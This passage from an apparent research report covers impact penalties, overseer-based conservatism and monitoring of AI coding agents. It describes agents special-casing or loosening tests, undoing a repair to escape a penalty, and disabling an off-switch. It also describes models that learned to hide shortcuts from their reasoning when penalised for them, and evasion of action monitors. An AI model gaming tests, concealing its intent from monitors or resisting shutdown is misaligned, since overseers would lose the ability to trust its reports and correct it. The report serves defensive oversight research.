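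Someone would also have to choose how far ahead to simulate and which consequences to show. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may not capture processes with many stages, and agents often do that kind of work. A rater who receives thousands of replayed orders could easily overlook a one-cent error.

### Putting a penalty on change

Developers could reduce an agent's reward whenever it alters its surroundings, instead of waiting for a person to object. A formula that measures such changes is called an impact measure. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) justify caution by citing a warning from a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. A goal that covers only one part of the environment may implicitly treat the rest as unimportant, so an agent might cause major disruption for a tiny gain.

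In 2017, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed limiting how much an agent changes chosen features of the world. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making other situations harder to reach. An agent that breaks a vase gets a penalty because no later action can restore it.

Turner and colleagues' measure, attainable utility preservation, looks at how an action changes what the agent could still achieve. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, which don't have to include the true one. For each goal i, Qᵢ(a) is the highest total score the agent could expect on that goal after taking action a, with later rewards counting slightly less. The method compares this with the score after doing nothing:

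penalty(a) = sum over the goals of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

scale = sum over the goals of Qᵢ(nothing)

adjusted reward = ordinary reward − λ × penalty(a) / scale

The vertical bars mean that gains and losses both count, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the shop example has three auxiliary goals, each worth up to 10: charging correct totals, rounding refunds item by item, and keeping last month's refund records as they were. A goal that needs one more edit loses 0.1, and a goal that has become impossible is worth 0. With λ at 0.67, the default in the original experiments, the penalties are as follows.

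| Action | Correct totals | Old refund rule | Old refund records | Penalty | Taken off the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 9.9 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct the order rounding | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Special-case the test | 9.9 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Loosen the test | 9.9 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewrite the refund rule | 9.9 | 9.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Overwrite the refund records without a backup | 9.9 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.224 |

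The penalty singles out the overwritten records because the agent can't restore them. This is useful because a thumbs-down wouldn't distinguish lost records from a loosened test. But the requested fix and the unwanted refund rule get the same penalty, since each takes one edit to undo, and raising λ would increase both penalties equally. The special-cased test gets no penalty, so it scores very slightly better than the real repair.

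A fourth goal, such as having a test that catches one-cent errors, would put a penalty of 0.1 on the loosened test. That still wouldn't distinguish the loosened test from the requested repair unless the designer also said which changes the request covers, and requests are often vague about this. A developer who asks for correct order totals might also want refunds to follow the same rule, or might strongly object to that change.

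Broad requests make it even harder to tell whether an agent has overstepped. Wynter also gave agents five correct pull requests and asked them to review the changes and fix any problems. Working alone, the small model edited code in 16 of 25 runs, and the medium and large models each did so in all 25. Because the instruction permitted edits, measuring change alone couldn't show whether the agents had gone too far.

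Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to pursue goals. An agent that avoids being switched off keeps more ability to pursue every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this, and people would find the agent harder to correct. However, the penalty also applies to welcome improvements.

The comparison with doing nothing also requires choosing a baseline. If the measure compared the shop with its state when the agent started, customers' new orders would count as changes, and the agent might have a reason to stop them. If the measure instead compared the shop with how it would have been had the agent never acted, the penalty for a good repair would last as long as the repair did. An agent could then fix the rounding, collect the reward and put the fault back to end the penalty.

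Turner and colleagues saw the equivalent in simulation, where an agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and then put the vase back to break. Their own method compares acting with not acting at each step, so the agent gets no further penalty for a finished repair.

They tested the method in five small grid worlds, with randomly generated auxiliary goals. An ordinary agent pushed a crate into a corner and couldn't get it out, bumped into a person, and disabled its own off-switch. The version that planned several steps ahead avoided every side effect in the five tests. In further tests with a simpler version, even five random goals could be enough. But when λ was above 1, the simpler agent never completed tasks that ended on reaching a goal, because the penalty for finishing was greater than the reward. A software project has far too many possible states to calculate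 these values exactly.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the penalty to language-model agents. The agent proposes several actions, and one of the options is always a safe default such as doing nothing. Weaker models or other scoring programs, called overseers, rate each option, and the penalty adds up how far their ratings differ from those of the default. The system also adjusts λ as it goes:

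new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the violation rate the user will tolerate, η scales each adjustment, and the loss is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise. With α at 0.05 and η at 1, λ rises by 0.95 after each violation and falls by 0.05 after each safe action. In tests on modified SWE-bench tasks, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that was deliberately working against them, and the violation rate ended close to the target.

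This offers a principled way to set λ, but it requires information about when violations happen, which is missing when side effects are hidden. If people noticed only 20 per cent of violations and the system held the noticed rate at 5 per cent of actions, the true rate would be 25 per cent, because the guarantee would cover only recorded losses.

### When the evidence becomes a target

Evidence can become less reliable once it affects the reward. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's reasoning, the notes it writes while working out an answer. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from the model's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026).

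Over the run, hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61 per cent less frequent, while features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If shortcuts themselves rose by 26 per cent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts in the other run. The run was small and was not used for any released model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other training. Its direction fits earlier work, though. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising "bad thoughts" left most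 of the misbehaviour in place and taught models to hide their intent.

Training against the Qwen monitor greatly reduced shortcuts, but this doesn't contradict the point above, because the monitor read actions, which are harder to hide than reasoning. A model can stop writing about a shortcut and still take it, but it can't edit a test without leaving an edit in the record. It can still switch to an action that isn't on the monitor's list, which is why the Qwen team updated the list. An evaluation that uses the same list can't show how many shortcuts the monitor missed.

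Companies therefore have good reason to keep some checks out of training. A company could penalise edits to protected tests, for instance, and use a separate review of trajectories only to measure how often agents take shortcuts. If violations of the trained check fell but the review still found as many shortcuts, the model would probably have learned to avoid detection.

Google follows a similar policy. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's statement that it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. Google does use what the monitors find to make training environments harder to exploit. In the payment example, this would mean adding more orders to the tests when a reviewer finds a special case, without penalising the model for the words that revealed it.

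Keeping a check out of training means the model gets no direct correction for problems that only that check can detect. The separation is also never complete. If a company repeatedly tests new versions and releases the one with the fewest reported shortcuts, it will gradually favour models that do well on the check, whether they are honest or just hard to catch. This pressure is weaker than a reward on every task, and the company can reduce it by replacing the check from time to time.

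### What the extra evidence costs

The extra cost per task varies a lot between these remedies, and only Wynter's study puts it in dollars.

| Remedy | Extra work or cost for each task |
|---|---|
| Judge the trajectory | A model or program examines the full record of every attempt |
| Screen the task beforehand | With the most informative instructions, a model takes about 27 steps for each of three votes, once per task |
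| Check for deleted files | $0.05 for the small model, $0.03 for the medium one and $0.51 for the large one |
| Rate after a simulated outcome | A simulation, then a rating that takes the outcome into account |
| Penalise change with several overseers | Every overseer scores every proposed action at every step |

The deletion check raised the total cost of a change by 13 to 42 per cent, partly because agents needed more attempts to repair what they would otherwise have deleted. An impact penalty can be much more demanding, since five overseers scoring four options at each of 50 steps would produce 1,000 scores for one task. The Qwen team's web-page judge planned all its clicks at once, which took far fewer model calls than deciding each click after seeing the last result.

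Reducing the time people spend on review is harder. Even with Microsoft's redesigned review display, participants took almost four minutes to catch an error, and few users would spend that long on every task they rate.

A company can estimate how common hidden side effects are by reviewing a random sample of trajectories. If reviewers examined 300 and found no hidden side effects, the company could be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 1 per cent, assuming the reviewers missed nothing. If they caught only half of all side effects, the limit would be 2 per cent. A sample of this size could show whether agents often loosened tests, but it would probably miss an agent that deleted customer records once in 10,000 tasks.
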